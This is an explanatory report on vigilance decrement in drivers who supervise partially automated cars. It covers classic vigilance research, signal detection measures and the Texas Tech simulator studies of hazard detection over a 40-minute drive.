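# Vigilance decrement when monitoring the road in simulated automated driving: performance, workload and stress compared with classic vigilance tasks

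## What a supervising driver must do, and what vigilance research had found

Many cars now on sale can steer and control their own speed on a highway, but the driver must watch the road. Suppose such a car has kept to its lane and slowed for traffic on a straight, quiet stretch for an hour, without the driver needing to touch anything. It then approaches a ladder lying in the lane. Its sensors do not detect the ladder, so it neither brakes nor sounds a warning. The driver must notice the ladder and act in time to avoid hitting it.

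Engineers and psychologists use the term "automation failure" for a situation that the automated system does not detect or handle, often without warning. Such failures can be far apart. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review from Tufts University, cites an analysis of one automated car on real roads in which the driver had to intervene only every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles an hour, that is about two and a half to four hours of watching between interventions.

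Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s. They call it vigilance, which means keeping attention on a task for a long time to detect rare, unpredictable signals. Their best-known finding is that the longer people do the task, the more signals they miss and the more slowly they respond to those they catch. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Simulator studies that began at Texas Tech University in 2018 tested whether it also occurs in drivers of partly automated cars.

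### The driver's duty at each level of automation

SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into six levels. The table follows the summary of the 2014 version in *Underload on the Road*, and the last column gives the driver's duty.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Drive |
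| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and car | Driver | Drive, with help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial automation | Car | Driver | Watch the road at all times and step in unprompted |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Car | Car | Take over when the car requests it |
| 4 | High automation | Car | Car | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Full automation | Car | Car | Nothing |

Drivers at Levels 0 and 1 also have to watch the road, but they do so while steering or working the pedals, as part of driving. Level 2 is the only level at which the car does the driving and the driver must still watch constantly. At Level 3, the driver must instead respond to a request to take over. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) made the same distinction in its review of an older scale from the US road safety agency. On that scale, a Level 2 driver must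 be available at short notice with no advance warning, while a Level 3 driver need not monitor constantly and gets a comfortable time in which to take over. Watching for the ladder is therefore a duty at Level 2, but a Level 3 driver who was reading when the car hit it would not have neglected any duty in the table.

Research papers don't always separate the levels as clearly as the table does. *Underload on the Road* groups Levels 1 to 3 together as "partially automated driving" and states that drivers must monitor the vehicle throughout, although its own table assigns monitoring at Level 3 to the system. A paper on "partially automated" driving may therefore concern people who have to watch the road or people who don't, which is worth checking before treating its results as evidence about vigilance.

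Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with Level 2 automation in a 1983 paper on industrial automation, *Ironies of Automation*. As Cabrall and colleagues recount it, automation turns an operator into a monitor who must take over when something goes wrong. Meanwhile, the operator loses manual skill through lack of practice, along with the feel for normal operation needed to handle unusual cases. Citing the wartime vigilance experiments, Bainbridge added that it is "impossible" for anyone, however motivated, to keep an effective watch on a source where very little happens. That is stronger than the experiments warrant, because they found only that vigilance declined, and not in everyone.

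### Events, signals and errors

In vigilance research, an event is anything the observer must inspect, and a critical signal is the rare event that calls for a response. *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), a US Army research plan, describes a typical task in which the operator responds to rare, unpredictable signals but does not respond to the more frequent harmless ones.

A driver might supervise an automated car on a road where another car waits at each side street. Nearly all the waiting cars have stopped behind the line, but occasionally one has rolled into the lane. The automated system cannot distinguish between the two, so the driver must brake for any car in the lane. Every waiting car is an event, and one in the lane is a critical signal. If the driver passes 210 waiting cars in 35 minutes, the event rate is six per minute.

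Four things can happen at a side street. Braking for a car that is over the line is a hit, and failing to brake for it is a miss. Braking for a car that is safely behind the line is a false alarm, and driving past it is a correct rejection. Suppose 10 of the 210 cars are over the line, and the driver brakes for 9 of them and for 10 of the other 200. The hit rate is then 90 percent and the false-alarm rate 5 percent.

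Over the next 35 minutes, with the same numbers of cars, the driver brakes for 8 of the 10 dangerous cars and only 4 of the 200 harmless ones. Detection has dropped to 80 percent. But has the driver become worse at seeing which cars are over the line, or just slower to reach for the brake when in doubt? Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates the two. It measures sensitivity, meaning how well an observer tells critical signals from harmless events, as

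d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. In this example d′ is about 2.9 in both periods. The driver can tell the cars apart as well as before. What has changed is response bias, the readiness to respond at all, which has become more conservative: fewer hits and fewer false alarms together. Had the driver gone on braking for 10 harmless cars while catching only 8 dangerous ones, d′ would have fallen to about 2.5, and that would be a loss of sensitivity.

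### Mackworth's clock

The first systematic experiments on vigilance came out of the Second World War. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that meant a German submarine. They were trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates the request to 1943, and Mackworth published the main results in 1948.

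Mackworth's apparatus was a greatly simplified radar screen. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes people watching a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface. The pointer jumped the same distance every second, but on rare occasions it made a double jump, which the observer had to report. In the terms above, each jump was an event, each double jump was a critical signal, and the event rate was 60 per minute. Shalev gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. The two figures agree if the signals fell within 20 minutes of each half-hour. By either figure, at least 99 in 100 jumps needed no report.

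*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on the work of tank crews, reports that when observers kept watch for two hours without a break, their detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then more gradually for the rest of the session. Shalev calls the same drop drastic and says performance stayed low afterwards. A 10 percent drop is perhaps not drastic in itself, but it came early, on a task that anybody could do perfectly well for a minute or two.

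Mackworth also varied the conditions. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance fully. In another version, people watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message to try harder. In a third version, Mackworth added a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and warned people to expect more signals then, but this had no effect. An interruption evidently brought attention back, while knowing that the next stretch mattered was not enough to do so.

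### How large the decline is, and when it comes

Later laboratories found the same downward curve, though from different starting points. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, reproduces three early curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85 percent to about 75. In the other two, it fell from roughly 67 and 72 percent to slightly above 50 after one to two hours.

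In the research surveyed by *Vigilance and Target Detection*, performance stops declining 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of the loss occurs within the first 15. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the decline ended after about 35 minutes. The loss was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, and larger for moving ones, such as the clock's pointer. Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. If that is right, part of the decline found with the clock has little to do with attention.

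Teichner called the decline "more presumed than established" and found no study that met his original standards. One of his complaints is also relevant to driving experiments. Researchers usually divide a session into equal blocks of time, called periods of watch, and average the results within each one. In the early studies these blocks often lasted 10 to 30 minutes. Because most of the decline occurs in the first half-hour, averaging over blocks that long hides its steepest part.

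Group averages also hide differences between individuals. The 1961 Army plan mentions an experiment in which 20 to 50 percent of one group showed no decline.

A longer-running dispute concerns what declines. In 1963 two research teams applied signal detection theory to vigilance. One found that observers had grown more conservative, the other that their sensitivity had dropped. *Vigilance and Target Detection* mostly supports the first finding and confines true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, such as those with a fast event rate and signals that are hard to make out. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third possibility. An observer who looks away or daydreams for part of the watch, much like a driver looking at the dashboard, produces neither hits nor false alarms during that time. In the totals, this is difficult to distinguish from a conservative shift combined with a loss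 of sensitivity.

### What makes watching harder

A higher event rate worsens performance, even when the extra events need no response. At 30 events a minute instead of 5, for example, people detect fewer critical signals and respond to them more slowly, and their performance declines more steeply over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites experiments that found this effect even when the likelihood of an event being critical was held constant, so the effect is not due only to critical signals making up a smaller share of events. Irregular timing also worsens performance, since observers who cannot predict the next event have no safe moment to rest.

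Observers also perform worse when they are unsure where a signal will appear, and they increasingly watch the places where signals are most likely. Faint or brief signals are easier to miss. In one experiment with sounds, the researchers turned up the volume halfway through the session, and detection improved for the rest of it.

Experiments with more complex displays gave mixed results. When one researcher had people monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the very first signal. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. A road scene is far more complex than a clock face, so it is unclear how well the laboratory findings apply to driving.

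For decades, most psychologists attributed all this to boredom. Vigilance tasks looked easy, and the standard explanation was that too little stimulation lowered arousal. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argued the opposite, based on a review of studies of different types of task, self-reported mental workload, brain measures of effort, and stress. People finish a vigil less engaged and more distressed than when they started, and harder tasks make both changes larger. The review explains this with an overload account, in which monitoring uses up attention faster than it recovers. The rival underload account keeps the older idea that people drift off because they have too little to do.

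### The prediction for drivers

If supervising a Level 2 car is a vigilance task, drivers should miss more hazards and respond more slowly as the drive goes on. They should also rate the work as demanding and finish more distressed than they started. The ratings are more useful for telling this account from the underload account, which also predicts missed hazards but does not naturally predict that people who sit in a self-steering car doing nothing visible will call it hard work.

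It was not certain that supervising drivers would show this decline. Many road hazards are large and easy to see, unlike a faint blip. Experienced drivers have also had years of practice at spotting hazards, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people showed no decline after practicing a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic.

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), the first of the Texas Tech studies, tested the prediction with a 40-minute drive in a simulator. Its summary concludes that monitoring the road results in "workload, stress, and performance decrements". Here "decrements" refers only to performance, which fell, while the drivers rated their workload as high and their distress rose. The prediction did not say that automation reduces a driver's workload. Testing that claim would require comparing supervising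 with driving by hand, and these drivers only supervised.

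## How closely the simulated task matches a classic vigilance task

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, the psychologists behind the Texas Tech studies, wrote in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* that working with an automated car has the "classic hallmarks" of a vigilance task: a long watch for rare, unpredictable events. That is a fair description of supervising a Level 2 car. But the researchers also had to choose a road, hazards and a way for participants to respond, and they mostly made choices that brought the task closer to Mackworth's clock.

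### The drive

In the 2018 study, 22 young adults took the 40-minute drive, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They watched for cars stopped dangerously at intersections and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. The same team ran a follow-up in 2019, changing the procedure only to vary how demanding the task was. The details below describe the follow-up, which had 60 licensed drivers, according to Rice Magazine's *attention drivers*. The drivers were students, about 20 years old on average, who had held a license for three or four years.

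Each driver came alone into an unlit room, handed over any watch or phone, and sat in a racing seat with a steering wheel and pedals. Three monitors filled 135 degrees of the view. Drivers completed a stress questionnaire, viewed instruction slides and did a four-minute practice drive, in which on-screen messages reported every hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection. One stopped car in ten was dangerous during practice. The 40-minute drive that followed had no feedback, and only about one stopped car in 19 was dangerous. The researchers did not say how long this drive would last, so that drivers could not pace themselves or count down to the end.

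The road was straight, rural and foggy. The car drove itself in the middle of its lane at 60 miles an hour, so the driver did not have to use the wheel or pedals. Every stopped car was the same gray Audi, seen from the side. Safe cars were clear of the lane, while the front of dangerous ones stuck out 1.25 feet into it. The automation could not detect the difference, so the driver had to press a button when a car was dangerous.

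The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of 15. Two groups met a stopped car every two seconds (an event rate of 30 per minute), and two met one every four seconds (15 per minute). Over the whole drive, the first two groups each met 1,200 cars, 64 of them dangerous, and the other two each met 600, 32 of them dangerous. At each event rate, one group saw the cars alternate between left and right and knew that they would, while the other saw them on a random side.

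How often hazards appeared in the 2018 study is less clear. A table in *Underload on the Road*, by Thomas McWilliams and Nathan Ward, lists 15 critical events for that study. If that is the total for the whole drive, hazards were much rarer than in the 2019 follow-up, but if it is the number in each ten-minute period, the rate was almost the same as in the follow-up's faster groups. The second reading seems more likely because the team wanted to change little between the studies.

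At 60 miles per hour, a stopped car every two seconds also means an intersection every 176 feet, or 30 per mile, which no rural road has. The intersections are there to supply events at a steady pace, as the pointer's jumps did on Mackworth's clock.

### Two seconds at 60 miles an hour

Each stopped car came into view 175 feet ahead. At 60 miles an hour a car covers 88 feet per second, so the driver was

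175 ÷ 88 ≈ 2.0 seconds

away from it. The stopped car stayed on the screen for 325 milliseconds, during which the driver's car moved about 29 feet, and then it vanished. It was still 146 feet ahead, or about 1.7 seconds away.

Fog explains why a car would appear so late, but not why it would disappear again. On a real foggy road, the car would grow larger and clearer until the driver passed it. In the simulator, a driver who glanced at the dashboard for half a second could miss it. The difference the driver had to judge was also small. Seen from 175 feet, 1.25 feet spans about 0.4 degrees, a little less than the width of the full moon. That is easy to see given enough time, but much harder in a third of a second.

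Pressing a button is also much simpler than avoiding a crash. Hard braking from 60 miles an hour, at about 0.7 g, takes about 170 feet, so a driver who first saw the car at 175 feet would have had to brake at once to stop in time. In a similar experiment described by Mishler and Chen in *Boring but Demanding*, people took between 1.0 and 1.1 seconds on average to press a key after an oncoming car began to leave its lane. A Texas Tech driver who reacted as quickly would have travelled about half the distance before pressing the button. The driver would then have had about one second to take hold of the wheel, choose a direction and steer, which the experiment did not require.

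How long that would take depends heavily on the situation. EE World, a trade publication, reports that Eriksson and Stanton found drivers needed 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over from automation when nothing was urgent. An emergency would presumably shorten the longest times, but even the shortest takes up nearly all of the two seconds available here.

Responding with a button also meant that a false alarm had no consequences for the driver, whereas braking or swerving for a harmless car at 60 miles an hour can cause a crash. Drivers on a road might therefore be more reluctant to respond than the drivers in the simulator were. The hazard was also not quite as dangerous as the instructions suggested. In a 12-foot lane, a common width in the United States, a six-foot-wide car in the middle would have cleared the intruding car's nose by almost two feet.

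Pressing the button shows that the driver noticed the car and judged its position correctly, but not that the driver would have avoided it. Mackworth's clock test had the same limitation, although avoidance was not part of that task.

### Hazards on the screen and on the road

The faster groups met 96 dangerous cars an hour (16 every ten minutes) and the slower groups met 48, compared with about 24 signals an hour on Mackworth's clock.

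McWilliams and Ward's figure of one intervention every 150 to 250 miles, quoted earlier, appears to be a slip. They cite *A temporal analysis of safety drivers taking back control* (Corcoran, McGehee and Noonan, 2019), which converted mileage data that Waymo had released for its test cars in 2018 into time and found that there were typically 150 to 250 *hours* without a takeover request. In that many hours, the faster version of the simulator would have shown 14,400 to 24,000 hazards. If the figure in miles were right, then at 60 miles an hour the simulator would have shown 240 to 400 hazards for each real intervention.

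Newer figures for other test cars come from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2026), which collects reports of every disengagement, when a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. Companies with testing permits drove more than nine million miles in the state between December 2024 and November 2025. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog drew on these reports for its figures on one company, Nuro, whose cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025 and 2,044 in 2024. Those distances take about 11 and 34 hours at a steady 60 miles an hour, and the simulated task would present roughly 1,000 and 3,300 hazards in that time.

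All of these were test cars with safety drivers, and the companies were trying to build cars that need no supervision. A Level 2 car on sale may need help more often, but to match the simulator's 96 hazards an hour, it would have to need help every five-eighths of a mile at 60 miles an hour.

Showing many hazards makes a decline easier to measure. With 16 hazards in a ten-minute period, each miss lowers a driver's hit rate for that period by about six percentage points. If the whole drive had only one hazard, each driver would supply a single hit or miss, and the researchers would need many drivers to trace a decline. McWilliams and Ward mention an experiment with 30 people and only two critical events per drive that found no significant difference in response between automated and manual driving. They suggest that so few events leave too little statistical power, but they also warn that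 frequent events may keep drivers alert.

By that argument, the simulator's high hazard rate should have made watching easier than it is on a road. Its high event rate should have made watching harder, since people detect fewer signals when they have to inspect more events. A supervising driver on an empty highway has far fewer hazards to find, but also doesn't have to check the position of a parked car every two seconds. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the decline in the simulator is a poor guide to how large the decline would be on the road.

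### Eighteen features of a classic task

Cabrall and colleagues compared driving experiments with classic vigilance tasks more systematically. They took the most-cited vigilance publication of each decade since the 1940s and extracted 18 features that classic tasks share. Four are the basic parts: someone who watches, a signal, harmless events (which they call noise), and a task. The other 14 describe those parts; for example, the signals are few and the task is long.

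They then searched for publications from 1948 to 2014 whose titles contained words for both vigilance and driving, and ended up with 69 experimental tasks from 39 publications. For each task, one reviewer recorded whether each feature was present, contradicted or unreported. Five volunteers rechecked 20 of the tasks, and their overlap scores correlated with the reviewer's at 0.83.

Cabrall and colleagues counted a task as a "driving vigilance task" only if both the thing to notice and the response belonged to ordinary driving. They included holding a speed of 120 kilometers an hour and staying in the middle of the lane, but not pressing a thumb button at the sound of a tone while driving. On average, the 39 driving tasks had 36 percent of the classic features and the 30 non-driving tasks had 64 percent. They concluded that experiments on driving vigilance have little in common with the tasks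 that produced the well-known decline in vigilance, and that researchers should be careful about applying findings from those tasks to driving.

Part of this gap comes from poor reporting. For the driving tasks, 46 percent of the features were unreported, against 13 percent for the others. The gap is much smaller among the reported features, where the driving tasks match on about 67 percent and the non-driving tasks on about 74 percent. The missing details are still informative, because signals are difficult to count when the instruction is to drive normally. Sixteen of the driving tasks had no specified signal at all, and only eight had a reported signal rate.

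The driving tasks did differ from classic vigilance tasks in other ways. The reviewer found no hard-to-perceive signal in any of the 39 tasks. In 20 of them, the signal developed from the harmless scene, as when a pedestrian steps off a curb, whereas a classic signal appears separately from the harmless events and the observer has to remember the difference. The four driving tasks most like a classic task had 12 of the 18 features (67 percent). In two of these, Hong Kong taxi drivers sat in their own parked taxis, watched a simulated road on a laptop, and pressed the brake when a pedestrian stepped out or a traffic light turned red.

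The review appeared before the Texas Tech studies, but under its rule their task would count as non-driving, because drivers don't normally respond to a hazard by pressing a button. The table applies the list of 18 features to the 2019 version of the task and, for comparison, to supervising a Level 2 car on a real road. The scores are this report's, not Cabrall and colleagues'.

| Feature of classic tasks | Texas Tech task | Supervising on a real road |
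|---|---|---|
| A watcher, a signal and a task (three features) | Yes | Yes |
| The watcher is alone | Yes | Sometimes |
| Signals are few (at most 90 an hour) | Slower groups only | Yes, far fewer |
| Signals come at unpredictable times | Yes | Yes |
| Signals are hard to perceive | Debatable | Sometimes |
| Signals are clear to someone who is alerted | Debatable | Usually |
| Signals are brief | Yes | Sometimes |
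| Signals come in unpredictable places | Random-side groups only | Yes |
| There are harmless events | Yes | Yes, but hard to count |
| Harmless events closely resemble signals | Yes | Sometimes |
| Harmless events are frequent | Yes | Depends on traffic |
| The task is long | Yes | On long trips |
| The watcher gets no feedback | Yes | Mostly |
| The task is monotonous | Yes | On quiet highways |
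| Signals and harmless events appear separately | Debatable | Often not |
| The watcher must respond | Yes, with a button | Yes, by driving |

The limit of 90 signals an hour comes from the traffic-safety researcher Carl Stroh, who doubted in 1971 that a task with more signals was still a true vigilance situation. The faster groups had 96 signals an hour, just over the limit.

Three rows are debatable. The dangerous cars were hard to make out in the time available, but about 14 percent of the drivers' ten-minute scores were perfect, so an attentive driver could see them. The last debatable row concerns whether the task required memory. Only one car was on the screen at a time, so the driver may have had to compare it with a remembered one, but the edge of the lane was also in view, and comparing the car's nose with that takes no memory.

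Thirteen of the 18 features were present in every group. If all the debatable features count as absent, the faster group with alternating sides has only those 13, or 72 percent. If they all count as present, the slower group with random sides has all 18. Even the lowest score is higher than that of any driving task in the review.

### What comes from the job and what from the design

Most of the features that the simulated task shares with real supervision are ones that Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton named: a long watch and rare signals that come at unpredictable times. Both are also monotonous, at least on a quiet highway. Any Level 2 driver who follows the instructions faces these conditions. Cabrall and colleagues expected automation to bring driving closer to the classic task. An earlier experiment in which drivers had to respond to a takeover request had half of the 18 features as reported,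 and they estimated that such requests in general could have about 83 percent.

The brief view, the steady stream of near-identical harmless cars and the solitary dark room are features of the experiment rather than of real automated driving. Mishler and Chen distinguish discrimination tasks, in which events arrive at fairly regular intervals and the observer picks out the few that matter, from identification tasks, in which there are no defined harmless events and signals appear at random times. The Texas Tech task is clearly a discrimination task, whereas supervising a real car is closer to an identification task.

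Mishler and Chen's own task also resembles a classic vigilance task. Their participants watched a 45-minute video in which 1,350 cars passed in the opposite lane, about one every two seconds, and pressed the space bar when one of the 68 hazardous cars crossed the center line. The pace and the share of hazards were almost the same as in the faster Texas Tech groups. But these hazards developed in front of the driver, who had five seconds to respond, and detection still declined. The decline evidently does not require hazards to be visible for only a third of a second. Both laboratories used a constant stream of harmless cars, so it is still unknown whether the decline requires one.

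Mishler and Chen also point out that licensed drivers already mostly know what a hazard looks like, so watching for one should take less mental work than a laboratory task. The Texas Tech drivers had less of that advantage because they had to learn the boundary between safe and dangerous.

Some psychologists have attributed the vigilance decrement to artificial displays. In 2014 Szalma and colleagues had people watch for signals while moving through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and detection stayed stable. The Texas Tech drivers also moved through a three-dimensional scene, but their detection declined, so motion and depth do not reliably prevent the decrement. The simulated road was extremely bare, however, and Greenlee and colleagues acknowledged that curves, dense traffic or scenery might have changed the result.

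Cabrall and colleagues urged researchers to consider that people outside the laboratory can stop watching, or watch less closely, when they choose. The 18 features don't cover this difference. A driver who notices their attention slipping can switch the automation off or pull over for coffee, but the students in the simulator could do neither. Drivers also usually know how far they have left to go, whereas the students didn't know when the drive would end.

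Like a dangerous Audi, the ladder in the earlier example would appear in the lane without warning after a long, uneventful stretch. But it would stay in view and grow larger as the car approached, and the driver would not have seen hundreds of harmless ladders in the previous half-hour.

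## How hazard detection changes during the drive

In both Texas Tech studies, drivers missed more dangerous cars as the drive went on. The 2018 paper, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, reports that detection "declined precipitously" and that drivers became slower to press the button for the cars they detected. According to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, the 22 drivers detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the 40-minute drive than at the beginning. Taken literally, this means a driver who started by detecting 90 percent of the dangerous cars would finish at 63 percent. The drivers' false-alarm rate stayed about the same throughout.

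Greenlee said in KTTZ's radio report *Studying the Safety of Self-Driving Cars* that the size of the decline was one of the biggest surprises of the research. According to Greenlee, people detect 80 or 90 percent of the hazards at first, and their detection falls by 10 to 40 percent within 30 or 40 minutes, depending on how hard the task is. The 2019 follow-up, which varied the difficulty, found drops toward the lower end of that range.

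### Four groups, one decline

In the follow-up's four groups combined, the hit rate was higher in the first ten minutes than in any later ten-minute period. The later periods did not differ reliably from one another.

Drivers also caught fewer dangerous cars when the task was harder, either because cars came every two seconds rather than every four or because drivers could not predict which side of the road the danger would be on. The event rate had the larger effect. Rice University reported that the best hit rate in the first ten minutes was close to 88 percent, so even at the start drivers missed about one hazard in eight.

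The hit rate fell most in the group with fast events and random sides, dropping 20 percentage points from the first ten minutes to the last. In the group with slow events and alternating sides, it fell only 6 points. Rice University's release gives the range as 7 to 21 points. The difference between the groups' declines was not statistically significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance and is not good evidence that a harder monitoring task makes the decline steeper.

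Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton suggested that they had too few data to detect a difference in steepness, which seems right, so their result doesn't show that the decline is equally steep at every level of difficulty. Drivers in the slow groups met only eight dangerous cars in each ten-minute period, so a 6-point drop is about half a car per driver. If a driver's true hit rate is 80 percent, chance alone will scatter the score on eight cars by about 14 points either way. Averaging over 15 drivers reduces the scatter to about 4 points, and the difference between two such averages has a scatter of about 5, so a 6-point drop is barely larger than the scatter. The 20-point drop, about three cars out of 16, is much harder to attribute to chance.

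### Sensitivity and bias

A falling hit rate alone cannot show whether drivers have become less sensitive to hazards or more conservative in reporting them. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) explains that false alarms help separate the two, because a loss of sensitivity raises them and a conservative shift lowers them. *The vigilance decrement* points out that reaction times do not help, because either change should slow people down.

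A driver may miss a ladder in the road because of lower sensitivity or a change in bias, and the remedy may depend on which. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually caused by a change in bias, but remedies for bias would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity instead.

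The Texas Tech team measured sensitivity with A′ (read "A prime") rather than the d′ introduced earlier. The formulas use H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, both as proportions. When H is at least as large as F,

A′ = 1/2 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)].

A value of 0.5 means that the driver is guessing, and 1 means perfect discrimination. A′ is an estimate of how often the driver would pick the dangerous car if a dangerous and a safe one appeared together. For response bias the team used

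B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF].

The bias measure runs from −1 to 1 (Pallier, 2002, *Computing discriminability and bias with the R software*). Zero means no bias, a positive value means a tendency to answer "no", and a negative value means a tendency to answer "yes".

Suppose a driver's hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60 during the drive, while the false-alarm rate falls from 0.05 to 0.04. At the start,

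A′ = 0.5 + (0.75 × 1.75) / (4 × 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.93,

B″D = (0.20 × 0.95 − 0.80 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 0.65.

At the end,

A′ = 0.5 + (0.56 × 1.56) / (4 × 0.60 × 0.96) ≈ 0.88,

B″D = (0.40 × 0.96 − 0.60 × 0.04) / (0.40 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.04) ≈ 0.88.

By these measures, the driver has become less sensitive and more conservative. Sensitivity also declined on the older measure, d′, which fell from about 2.5 to 2.0.

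The drivers in the 2019 study changed in the same two directions. The table gives the results for all four measures. Its third column is partial eta squared, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation is associated with time on the drive, after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Measure | Change during the drive | Size of the time effect | With faster events | With unpredictable sides |
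|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Fell | 0.15 | Lower | Lower |
| False-alarm rate | Fell | 0.20 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sensitivity (A′) | Fell | 0.06 | Lower | No significant difference |
| Response bias (B″D) | More conservative | 0.17 | More conservative | No significant difference |

Time had almost three times as large an effect on bias as on sensitivity. Bias also kept shifting toward "no" throughout the 40 minutes, although most of the loss in hits came early. The 2018 drivers look different because their hits fell sharply while their false alarms held steady. A change in bias alone would have reduced both, unless false alarms were already too rare to fall further.

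### The practice drive

Part of the change in bias may come from the practice drive, in which 10 percent of the stopped cars were dangerous, compared with 5.33 percent in the main drive. The researchers used the higher rate so that everyone would see enough hazards to learn what they looked like, though the slow groups still saw only about six among 60 stopped cars. Drivers may then have started the main drive expecting more hazards than it contained and pressed the button readily, then pressed it less as they learned how rare the hazards were.

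According to signal detection theory, a driver minimizes total errors (misses plus false alarms) by pressing only when what they see is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a dangerous car as from a safe one. Here p is the share of cars that are dangerous, so the threshold is 9 when p is 10 percent and almost 18 when p is 5.33 percent. With d′ fixed at 2.5, moving from the first threshold to the second lowers the hit rate from 64 to 54 percent and the false-alarm rate from 1.7 to 0.8 percent. A driver who first expects 10 percent of cars to be dangerous and then learns that the true share is 5.33 percent would therefore detect fewer of them, even without fatigue or a failure of attention.

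Earlier experiments suggest that people do adjust in this way. In *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) gave five groups the same 40-minute visual task but varied the proportion of signals from 2 to 36 percent. Both detections and false alarms rose with that proportion. The setup was close to the faster Texas Tech drive. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, the signal was a row with one slightly larger disk, and one group had 6 percent signals. Detections and false alarms tended to fall over time, observers became more conservative, and d′ did not change.

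Observers typically respond too often at first, then cut back to about one response per signal. The same review reports that the psychologist Craig found strong support for this pattern in 30 published studies. The invented driver above also fits it. With 16 dangerous and 284 safe cars in ten minutes, as in the faster groups, that driver would press the button about 27 times in the first period and 21 times in the last.

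Greenlee and colleagues acknowledged that practice with extra hazards could explain the change in bias. They argued that it could not explain the loss of sensitivity, because learning that hazards are rare does not make a dangerous car harder to tell from a safe one. They also noted that the 2018 drivers had practiced with extra hazards, yet their false alarms did not fall. This is evidence against practice being the whole explanation, but it does not show why the two studies differed.

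If practice did inflate hazard detection in the first ten minutes, part of the measured decline reflects that high starting point. Drivers on real roads have rarely, if ever, seen their car miss a hazard, so they would not start that high and might be conservative from the first mile.

### Did the drivers really lose sensitivity?

The argument about practice is sound if A′ measures only sensitivity, as researchers have often assumed. In *Triangles in ROC space*, Macmillan and Creelman (1996) showed that A′ depends on assumptions about how the evidence in the observer's mind is distributed, and that these assumptions change with the level of performance. They also sampled 40 of the 403 articles that cited the original papers on A′ and related measures. Of the 28 that used the measures on data, 25 justified the choice by saying that the measures made no such assumptions.

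A′ can therefore fall when only bias has changed. *The vigilance decrement* describes simulations by McCarley and colleagues in which true sensitivity stayed fixed and A′ dropped whenever bias moved away from neutral in either direction. Similarly, the error-minimizing driver has a d′ of 2.5 before and after learning the true odds, but A′ falls from 0.90 to 0.88. So practice with too many hazards could, in principle, have produced some of the apparent loss of sensitivity. This is a serious objection because the measured effect on sensitivity was small and the effect on bias was large. Recalculating the results with d′ would be a useful check, though it would not remove every difficulty.

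A related objection is that many vigilance experiments have very low false-alarm rates. As *The vigilance decrement* recounts, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that false alarms already close to zero cannot fall further, so if people become more conservative about reporting targets, the change shows up only as lost hits and looks like lost sensitivity. They had people watch for the names of four-legged animals among other words, and for one group they mixed in names of animals without four legs, which made false alarms more likely. When they compared responses to the real targets with responses to these lures alone, the shift toward conservative responding remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that Thomson and colleagues had misread earlier research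 and tested their idea on a new and atypical task.

This objection is weaker for the 2019 drive. Every safe car in that drive resembled a dangerous one, much as the lures resembled the targets. The false-alarm rate was evidently high enough to fall, since it did fall during the drive, and only about 11 percent of the drivers' ten-minute scores contained no false alarms.

Lapses of attention are harder to rule out. Suppose the invented driver, who starts with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, looks away from the road a quarter of the time by the end of the drive and presses nothing while looking away. Even if the driver's sensitivity and bias while watching stay the same, the hit rate falls to 0.60 and the false-alarm rate to 0.0375, almost exactly the figures in the worked example.

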